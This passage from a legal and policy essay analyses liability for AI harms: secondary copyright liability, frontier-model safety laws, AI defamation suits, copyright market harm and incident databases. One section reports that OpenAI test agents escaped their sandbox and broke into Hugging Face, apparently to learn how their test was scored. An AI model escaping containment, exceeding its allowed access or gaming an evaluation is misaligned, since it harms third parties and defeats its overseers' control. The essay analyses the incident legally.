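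Shavell also thought lawsuits work better than regulation when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, which is true of AI developers. This gap in knowledge may explain why most of the new laws require developers to write and follow their own safety plans instead of prescribing particular safeguards.

### Sony, Grokster and Cox

Another obstacle to lawsuits is that U.S. courts rarely hold the supplier of a useful tool liable for what its customers do with it. The leading cases come from copyright law, because film and music companies have repeatedly sued the makers of copying technology.

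In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorders to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used mostly to exchange copyrighted music and films. The software also had lawful uses, but the Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product to promote infringement, as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps. The defendants had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, and their advertising income rose as people used the software more. The Court also counted it against them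 that they had made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, but said this would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

The latest case, *Cox v. Sony*, concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after learning that they were downloading music illegally. A jury had awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. As Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* explains, a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. According to Mondaq, a service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

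The ruling seems to end a broader test under which many lower courts had held companies liable if they knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have left open other forms of secondary liability (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

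### What the tests would require of an AI developer

Suppose customers of a general image model use it to copy a publisher's comic-book characters and sell the prints. Under *Sony*, the developer need only show that it has many lawful customers. Under *Grokster*, the publisher would search the developer's advertisements and internal emails for signs that the developer wanted the copying. A slogan such as "any character, no licence needed" would help the publisher a great deal, but weak filters alone would not.

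*Cox* matters most if the publisher has complained. Suppose it has sent the developer 500 notices about one account, which the developer has kept open because the customer pays well. The publisher would have had a strong case under the older test of knowledge and material contribution, but it would probably lose under *Cox* because continuing to serve a known infringer is not encouragement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that the ruling will generally make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement.

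The publisher might still avoid *Cox* by arguing that the developer infringed its copyright directly. Cox only carried files that other people had made, while an image model running on the developer's servers produces the copy. The argument is weaker if customers run the model on their own computers.

*Cox* does not govern crimes or injuries outside copyright, but the Court has been similarly cautious there. In 2025 it unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers, although Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law. Secondary liability therefore works against suppliers who seek out criminal customers, but does little about careless ones. A developer whose model helps someone build a weapon will almost never have wanted that. A victim could sue a careless developer for negligence, but would have to persuade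 a court that the developer had a duty to guard against a stranger's crime.

### Safety duties for the most capable models

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that apply before any misuse occurs. All three focus on the most capable models, which they identify largely by how much computation was used to train them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
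|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
| Which harms? | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Largely the same as in California |
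| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model before release | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

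The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad, so its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. A developer that signs the Code promises to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused, but a company that refuses must still comply with the EU's AI Act by other means.

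SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and how it happens. The harm must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in a similar form.

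New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the Act follows California's approach, which relies on disclosure. This gives developers more freedom, but it also lets a company comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it.

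The American thresholds exclude most everyday misuse. If a gang used cloned voices to steal €18,000 from each of 1,000 pensioners, the total would be €18 million, far below California's threshold even if the thefts counted as one incident. Neither state's law gives victims a right to sue for compensation. These laws deal with rare disasters, so victims of ordinary fraud or harassment must rely on other laws.

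### When restricting a capability is justified

Testing and reporting do not determine when a developer should withhold a capability entirely. In an influential early paper, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argued that restrictions are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Their reasoning starts from what they call the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires a capability and misuses it, the misuse reaches a victim, and others respond. Society can intervene at any of these points. For example, an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages, and a chemical supplier can refuse to sell the ingredients of a toxin that an AI model has designed. If such measures work well enough, a developer has less reason to restrict its model.

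The main burden of restricting a general-purpose capability falls on lawful users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they concede that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They give the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

A filter that blocks most criminal requests can also refuse far more lawful ones. Suppose a coding assistant receives 10 million requests a month about computer security, 100 of them from criminals. A filter that blocks 95 of those 100 and only 1 per cent of the rest would refuse about 100,000 lawful requests, or more than 1,000 for each criminal request it blocks. That is a poor trade-off if the criminals would only have sent clumsy phishing emails, but arguably a good one if any of them would have shut down a hospital. Checking the identity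 of professional testers and exempting them would reduce the number of lawful requests refused, though it would not help an amateur who finds flaws in her spare time.

The case for restrictions is stronger now than it was in 2023. Anderljung and Hazell wrote then that malware produced by language models was often not very sophisticated, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's models discovered a previously unknown flaw and broke into another company. Governments have also made some of the voluntary measures the pair discussed, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, legally mandatory. But Anderljung and Hazell considered only misuse, which they defined as intentional, so their argument doesn't cover accidents. Most of the restrictions they considered control what outsiders can do with a model and offer little protection when the developer itself switches off the safeguards.

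### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

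OpenAI at first said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. In August METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the models' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. On either account, nobody had asked them to attack a company. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy. Only the human user has goal autonomy, but the user gives an AI agent solution autonomy, which is the freedom to choose the means. In this case, OpenAI chose the goal, and its agents found a criminal way to pursue it.

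The episode does not fit well into any of the four kinds of harm. An enabling capability, by definition, helps another person do wrong, and no such person was involved here. The closest alternative is harm to persons, if a company counts as a person and an intrusion counts as an injury to its property. But compensating Hugging Face would not address the wider danger that similar agents might break into a hospital or a bank.

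One could repair the definition to cover any capability that makes a wrongful act possible, whoever or whatever carries it out. Even then, sorting the harm would add little in this case. OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the test, removed the filters and built the sandbox, so it is easier to start with the actor. Sorting would be more useful if a travel agency had asked an AI agent to find cheap fares and the agent had broken into an airline's booking system. Responsibility might then fall on the developer, for how its model pursues goals, or on the agency, for the access and supervision it gave the agent.

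The new safety laws encourage testing for dangerous capabilities as a precaution, but here the test itself caused the harm. Developers who test image models for CSAM face a related problem, since the test may produce illegal pictures. Any rule that requires testing should therefore also require developers to contain the test.

California's safety law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED. The duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody died. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. A test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to elicit deception of the developer, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased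 catastrophic risk. EU law is no clearer, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and at least one of the models was unreleased.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older, more general law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition, which in California includes deceptive business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he challenges (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

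A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safe streets or clean water. The state can ask a court to end the nuisance without identifying each person it has harmed. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The state did not have to trace any child's illness to a particular tin of paint. This makes nuisance law attractive for general-purpose AI capabilities, whose danger extends well beyond the known victims.

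OpenAI ran the agents itself, so California does not need to prove secondary liability, even though OpenAI did not promote hacking the way the paint companies promoted their paint. The state may find it harder to show a continuing danger, because OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July. Some courts also resist extending nuisance law to new industries. For this reason, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers in 2021.

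The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to present the attack as a surprise. The complaint also reports that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is weaker evidence of foreseeability unless the state can show how many of the incidents came before the attack.

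OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Common practice is relevant to whether a company was careless, but American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most other owners did not provide radios. Pusateri's reply also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

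Others besides California are pursuing OpenAI. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall issued a subpoena in August over the company's safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

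### Proposals in the Senate

Criminal law is hardest to apply to the break-in. A person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a federal crime, but hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this difficulty at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thought consumer protection law and ordinary tort law could already support civil claims, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

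The hearing's chairman, Republican senator Josh Hawley, had just announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes would also face the criminal penalties for hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, names Democrat Chris Murphy as the bill's other sponsor.

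Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. Recklessness is much harder for a claimant to prove, because it usually requires showing that the defendant knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI might have been reckless. If the agents had instead escaped without warning from a well-designed sandbox, Hugging Face could recover its losses under Ohm's standard but not under a recklessness standard.

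The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would instead classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle the dispute in the chatbot suits over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. It would help Hugging Face less, because the agents escaped from an internal test and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone.

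Hawley has also proposed duties that would apply before harm occurs. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to stay ahead of China. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", but such commitments give Hugging Face no grounds to sue.

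Whether strict liability is fair depends on who controlled the danger. Under a long-standing American rule, someone who uses explosives must pay for the neighbours' broken windows, even if the user was careful, because the user chose to impose an unusual danger on them. A developer that removes a model's safeguards to test its hacking ability makes a similar choice. The comparison is weaker when a customer uses deceptive prompts to get a well-protected model to write a malicious program, because the developer did not choose that use and may have spent heavily to prevent it. Congress could reasonably make developers strictly liable for their own experiments while requiring proof of carelessness or recklessness when a customer misuses a released model.

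## Harm to reputation and to markets

When companies warn investors about "reputational harm", they usually mean damage to themselves, such as the embarrassment that the break-in at Hugging Face caused OpenAI. In harm-first allocation, the phrase covers only harm to outsiders, such as a builder whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted thief, or an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator trained on her work.

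### An outsider's reputation and the company's own

An error that hurts nobody else can badly damage a company's reputation. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A false answer about a small roofing firm could put it out of business without affecting Alphabet's share price.

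AI companies may need a legal duty to avoid false statements because bad publicity may not punish them for all the harm they cause. Suppose a chatbot's errors cost 1,000 self-employed tradespeople €5,000 each in lost work. Together they lose €5 million, but perhaps no newspaper would report any of their cases, and the chatbot's users have little reason to leave because they don't know that the answers were false.

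A company that worries mainly about embarrassment may also choose a poor remedy. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT was telling users he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had actually helped to expose. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, but he never sued, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off before writing his name, apparently because of a filter. Such a filter protects OpenAI from a lawsuit and Hood from a repeat of the falsehood, but it also hides the true story of his whistleblowing and affects everyone else called Brian Hood.

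Settlements can have the same limitation. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely linked him to the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. 報新聞 reports that the two sides settled that August and that Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and false statements in AI. The settlement resolved Meta's dispute with a prominent critic, but it does nothing for less famous people the chatbot writes falsehoods about unless his advice reduces errors generally.

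### Who makes a false statement that a model writes

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement to a third person that damages someone's reputation. If a man asks a chatbot for a fake news report that his business rival embezzled money, and then posts it, he is plainly responsible for the statement. The chatbot's provider may have supplied a capability that enabled the harm, but it has a good argument that it did not defame the rival, because it delivered the text only to the man, who knew it was false.

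Most of the lawsuits so far concern people who asked an honest question and received a false answer. The user has not lied, and the websites the model consulted may never have made the statement, which leaves the companies that built and offered the model as the parties to hold responsible.

A German court accepted this reasoning in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and claimed that the publisher was known for dubious practices, trapped customers in subscriptions and often changed its name. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

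On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court, in case 26 O 869/26, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI had summarised the search results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings, added advice to consumers and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) remarks that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

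German law usually requires a search engine to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Courts adopted this rule because a search engine can't check the whole web and people can't use the web without one. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google could compare a summary with the pages it cited, and users could still find those pages without a summary.

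The judges also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publisher could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for the rest. This is close to harm-first reasoning, since it starts with an injury and looks for someone to hold responsible. But the lack of another defendant does not by itself show that Google is the right one, and the judges' point about control is more persuasive.

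It is harder to tell who controls a model's output when a company rents the model from a developer. Suppose a hotel guide in Lisbon uses a rented model to summarise guests' reviews, and one summary invents an infestation of bedbugs. The guide can delete the sentence at once and check future summaries against the reviews, so it is the natural target for an order to stop. The developer becomes a better target if the same falsehood appears in every product that uses its model.

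Security Management reports that Google will appeal against the Munich ruling. The judges accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom little weight because an algorithm's output mainly reflected Google's business and the output in this case was based on untrue facts. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied free-speech protection to AI statements.

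### Fault, notice and warnings

The publisher did not have to prove that Google had been careless, because German law does not require fault for an order to stop. Damages generally do require fault, but the publisher did not seek them in these proceedings. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

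Mark Walters, an American radio host, failed on both standards. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary included an accusation, not found in the lawsuit, that Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was invented.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026). First, it held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, because Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things and had seen repeated warnings. Second, it held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, it held that he had not shown any recoverable damage, as he admitted that he had lost nothing.

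The dispute over fault matters most for later cases. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make false statements. The judge replied that liability on that basis would amount to strict liability. Walters had not identified any precaution that a careful company would have taken and OpenAI had not. On his blog, law professor Eric Goldman called the case terrible and cautioned against reading much into it (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, 2025). He also noted that if courts judge care by industry practice, a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets its own standard.

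Starbuck's second lawsuit, against Google, tests whether a complaint to the company changes the result. It concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false accounts of sexual assaults and of Starbuck shooting a man in the leg. Both sides treat him as a public figure, so he has to prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. He says Google's legal department received his written notices on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements. If those notices identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible read them and did nothing, he has a serious argument.

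Starbuck also relies on statements from Google's chatbot, which allegedly told him that Google had deliberately biased it against political opponents and that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) highlights this unusual way of proving actual malice. The chatbot's statements are weak evidence unless Google's records confirm them. A chatbot can produce a plausible confession in response to a leading question, and Starbuck himself argues that this one invents facts.

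In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams nevertheless refused to dismiss the suit (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She had to decide only whether Starbuck's account was possible, so her ruling is weak evidence of his chances at trial. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams postponed ruling on Google's argument about warnings until there was evidence of which warnings people had seen. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the Georgia court's approach, does not require proof that a reader believed the falsehood.

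Starbuck first complained in December 2023, after Bard linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Bard had also offered arguments for his execution. He tagged Google's chief executive in a post on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day, although he says the falsehoods continued. The Munich publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that the email address could not handle the complaint, so they used an online form, and 22 days later Google asked for more information. Two complaints prove little, but the difference fits a company that responds faster to publicity than to harm.

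A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, has a stronger claim than Walters or Starbuck. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that its salespeople noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers said they had read on Google about a government lawsuit against the company. No such lawsuit existed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told him the claim was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. It appears to be a private claimant, so negligence would probably be enough.

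Wolf River might also be able to name a precaution, which Walters could not. It alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim, and the Munich judges thought Google could compare its summaries with their sources. Failing to make that comparison looks more like carelessness than knowing that models make mistakes does. Google could answer that an automatic check would miss some errors and delete some accurate summaries, but the argument would then be about how well the check works and what its drawbacks are.

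| Case | Fault the claimant must prove | Role of warnings | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publisher v. Google | None for an order to stop | Users' ability to check was no excuse | Injunction; Google has announced an appeal |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Actual malice; the judge found no proof of negligence either | Helped show that a reasonable reader would not believe the answer and that OpenAI had taken care | OpenAI won |
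| *Starbuck v. Google* | Actual malice | Left until the parties have exchanged evidence | Going ahead |
| Wolf River v. Google | Probably negligence | Undecided | Sent back to state court in January 2026; 報新聞 found no ruling on the merits by mid-November |

In Munich, Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The German broadcaster DW reported that the judges rejected this because the overview was a complete statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. They compared its readers to people who see only a newspaper's front page. They added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

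The German and American rulings are easier to reconcile when we consider who read the statements. Riehl, a journalist, had good reason to distrust ChatGPT's summary. A homeowner choosing a solar company may spend ten seconds on the answer and then call a competitor. In either case, the person the statement injures never agreed to the warning. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should therefore count for less than a specific one, such as a note next to the claim saying that none of the linked pages mentions a lawsuit.

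### Market harm in American copyright law

An AI product can take customers from the people whose work went into it even if everything it says is true and so defames no one. In American copyright law, much of the argument about this loss concerns fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

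Authors have argued that AI training harms their market in three ways. A model might reproduce a book, so that people read the copy instead of buying the original. Training without permission might deprive authors of licence fees. Or the model might produce so many competing books that the originals sell less well, even if none of the new books copies a sentence. Lawyers call this last effect market dilution.

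Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about market dilution in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition. He thought copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

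Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Meta won anyway, because the 13 authors had presented no meaningful evidence of market dilution. He thought the effect would vary by author, since generated novels might not reduce Agatha Christie's sales but could keep a new crime writer from finding readers.

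Suppose a woman writes gardening guides that sell 4,000 copies a year, and her sales fall to 2,800 after 300 AI-generated guides appear online. On Alsup's view, the loss is ordinary competition. On Chhabria's view, it could defeat a claim of fair use, but the writer would need evidence that the generated guides caused the fall, rather than something like a recession or a rainy summer. She would probably also need evidence that copying books had made the model much better at writing them.

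Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences. Any unlicensed use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting such fees would show market harm in every case. A Delaware court had taken a different view in February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, when it recognised a potential market for AI training data and rejected a fair-use defence. Ross had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing legal research tool, so the threat to the original's market was unusually direct. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, considers the law unsettled because the same four factors have led to different results depending on the source of the data, the closeness of the markets and the type of system.

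Anthropic nevertheless agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Alsup had ruled that Anthropic was not entitled to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and that buying a copy later did not excuse the earlier theft. The amount therefore reflects how Anthropic got the books. The authors did not get the money by proving lost sales, so it is little evidence of how Anthropic's model affected the market for their books.

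### Which actors copyright duties reach

Fair use is a defence for whoever made the copy, so disputes over training mostly involve developers. A company that rents a finished model usually has not itself copied the training data, though it might infringe copyright if its product reproduces a protected work for a customer.

Kochetkov studied how 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 deal with the use of copyrighted works in AI training. He divided the relevant passages into eight categories. One of these, the distribution of responsibility, accounted for 20.0 per cent of the labels he assigned to EU documents, 22.5 per cent for the United States and 23.2 per cent for Britain. These figures measure how often the documents discuss who should do what, not how well they enforce those responsibilities.

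The documents place the main responsibility on developers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer that signs keeps its copyright duties whether it builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company. The European Parliament wants both providers and deployers to disclose their use of copyrighted material, but its resolution is not binding. Kochetkov found that no enforcement mechanism in the documents applied to deployers. The finding is limited because he coded the documents alone and left out liability for infringing outputs, where deployers are more exposed.

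He proposes assigning each duty to whoever is able to carry it out. Developers would record each work they use, because only they can create that record. Regulators would set the standard for audits, and collecting societies would distribute payments. Authors would not have to monitor training data, which they can't see. In a British government survey he cites, 22 per cent of artists reported that AI companies had used their work, and 63 per cent were unsure. His proposal matches harm-first allocation on who should keep the records, but he reaches that answer by asking who holds the evidence, without first having to decide what kind of harm authors had suffered.

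### Publishers and lost clicks

A news site can lose readers to an AI summary that copies none of its sentences. Copyright protects the way an article expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so a summary in new words may be lawful even if it removes any reason to open the article. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025 American Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. They clicked on a link in the summary itself in only 1 per cent of visits with a summary. Summaries may appear more often for questions that need only a short answer, so they may not have caused the whole difference.

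Some publishers have turned to competition law. The education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews. They essentially argued that Google used its power in search to obtain their content for summaries, because publishers need to appear in its results. A federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled against both in an order dated 30 September 2026. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), Mehta found that their claims rested on an "expectation", not on an agreement with Google. Another federal court had dismissed a similar suit earlier in the year.

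In these cases, market harm alone is not enough to assign responsibility. A bakery that loses half its customers to a better one has suffered a real loss, but nobody owes it compensation. Publishers likewise have to show that Google did something wrong, such as copying their articles or abusing a dominant position, and their lost traffic does not show this.

Regulators can impose duties on Google without waiting for a publisher to win that argument. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority now requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in its AI search features. The rule applies to the company that runs the search engine, whoever trained the model, but it covers only what users in Britain see. Kochetkov, quoting a Creative Commons analysis, notes that a creator can be credited and still lose the traffic that paid for the work. A right to stay out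 of the summaries while remaining in the search results would help more. When France's competition authority examined Bard, it found that publishers who wanted to keep their content out of AI training had to block Google from crawling it altogether.

### A sexual deepfake of an actress

Suppose an actress in Dublin appears in a children's television series and advertises a dairy's yoghurt. A stranger uses an app to make a realistic sexual video of her and posts it on a social network. Many viewers believe it is real, and the dairy cancels her €80,000 contract. The video has harmed her dignity, reputation and earnings.

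These injuries do not always occur together. If the stranger had labelled the video as AI-generated, viewers would have had no reason to believe she took part, so a defamation claim would be weak. She would still have been humiliated, and a nervous dairy might still have cancelled.

A fake video of a performer who sells sexual videos of herself could take paying subscribers from her without making anyone think less of her. Judges in copyright cases worry about a similar kind of substitution, but copyright may not help her if the fake copies none of her videos. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A 2024 Tennessee law, the ELVIS Act, extends liability to suppliers of software whose primary purpose is to imitate people's voices or likenesses without permission, so it probably wouldn't cover a general video generator.

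Separating kinds of harm should not let a claimant recover twice for the same loss. If a court values the Dublin actress's humiliation at €30,000 and her lost contract at €80,000, she should receive €110,000 in total, even if she claims for the contract under both privacy law and defamation law.

The stranger is responsible for all of the harm, though he can be held to account only if someone finds him. The app's provider may share responsibility if it lacked reasonable safeguards. The network's share depends on when it learned of the video. If the dairy cancelled on Tuesday and the network first learned of the video on Wednesday, leaving it up for another week prolonged her humiliation but did not cause her to lose the contract.

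## What incident databases show about harms and actors

Incident databases give a wider view than lawsuits of who gets hurt and which companies were involved. They also record harms that never reached a court, such as those where the victim had no defendant to name or no lawyer willing to take the case. Researchers mostly use the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

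### What each database counts as an incident

People submit news articles and other documents to AIID through a public web form, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Implicated" means, roughly, that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank clerk stopping a pensioner from paying a scammer who cloned her grandson's voice. A robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't qualify. Editors file a weakness that nobody has exploited as an "issue" instead.

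AIAAIC also relies on contributions from the public. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 2025). *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AIAAIC incidents, found that the repository included most of the incidents in the other two databases, but that its contributors used terms inconsistently.

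The OECD uses language models to screen news about roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps about 10 to 30, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event is an incident if AI led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or to a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights. It is a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm. Another model then writes a summary and labels the type of harm, its severity and the people affected.

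All three databases depend heavily on journalists, so they tend to include a fake advertisement starring Tom Hanks but miss a voice-cloning scam that a pensioner reports only to her bank. This also makes changes over time hard to interpret. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable, so at least some of the rise may reflect growing coverage of AI.

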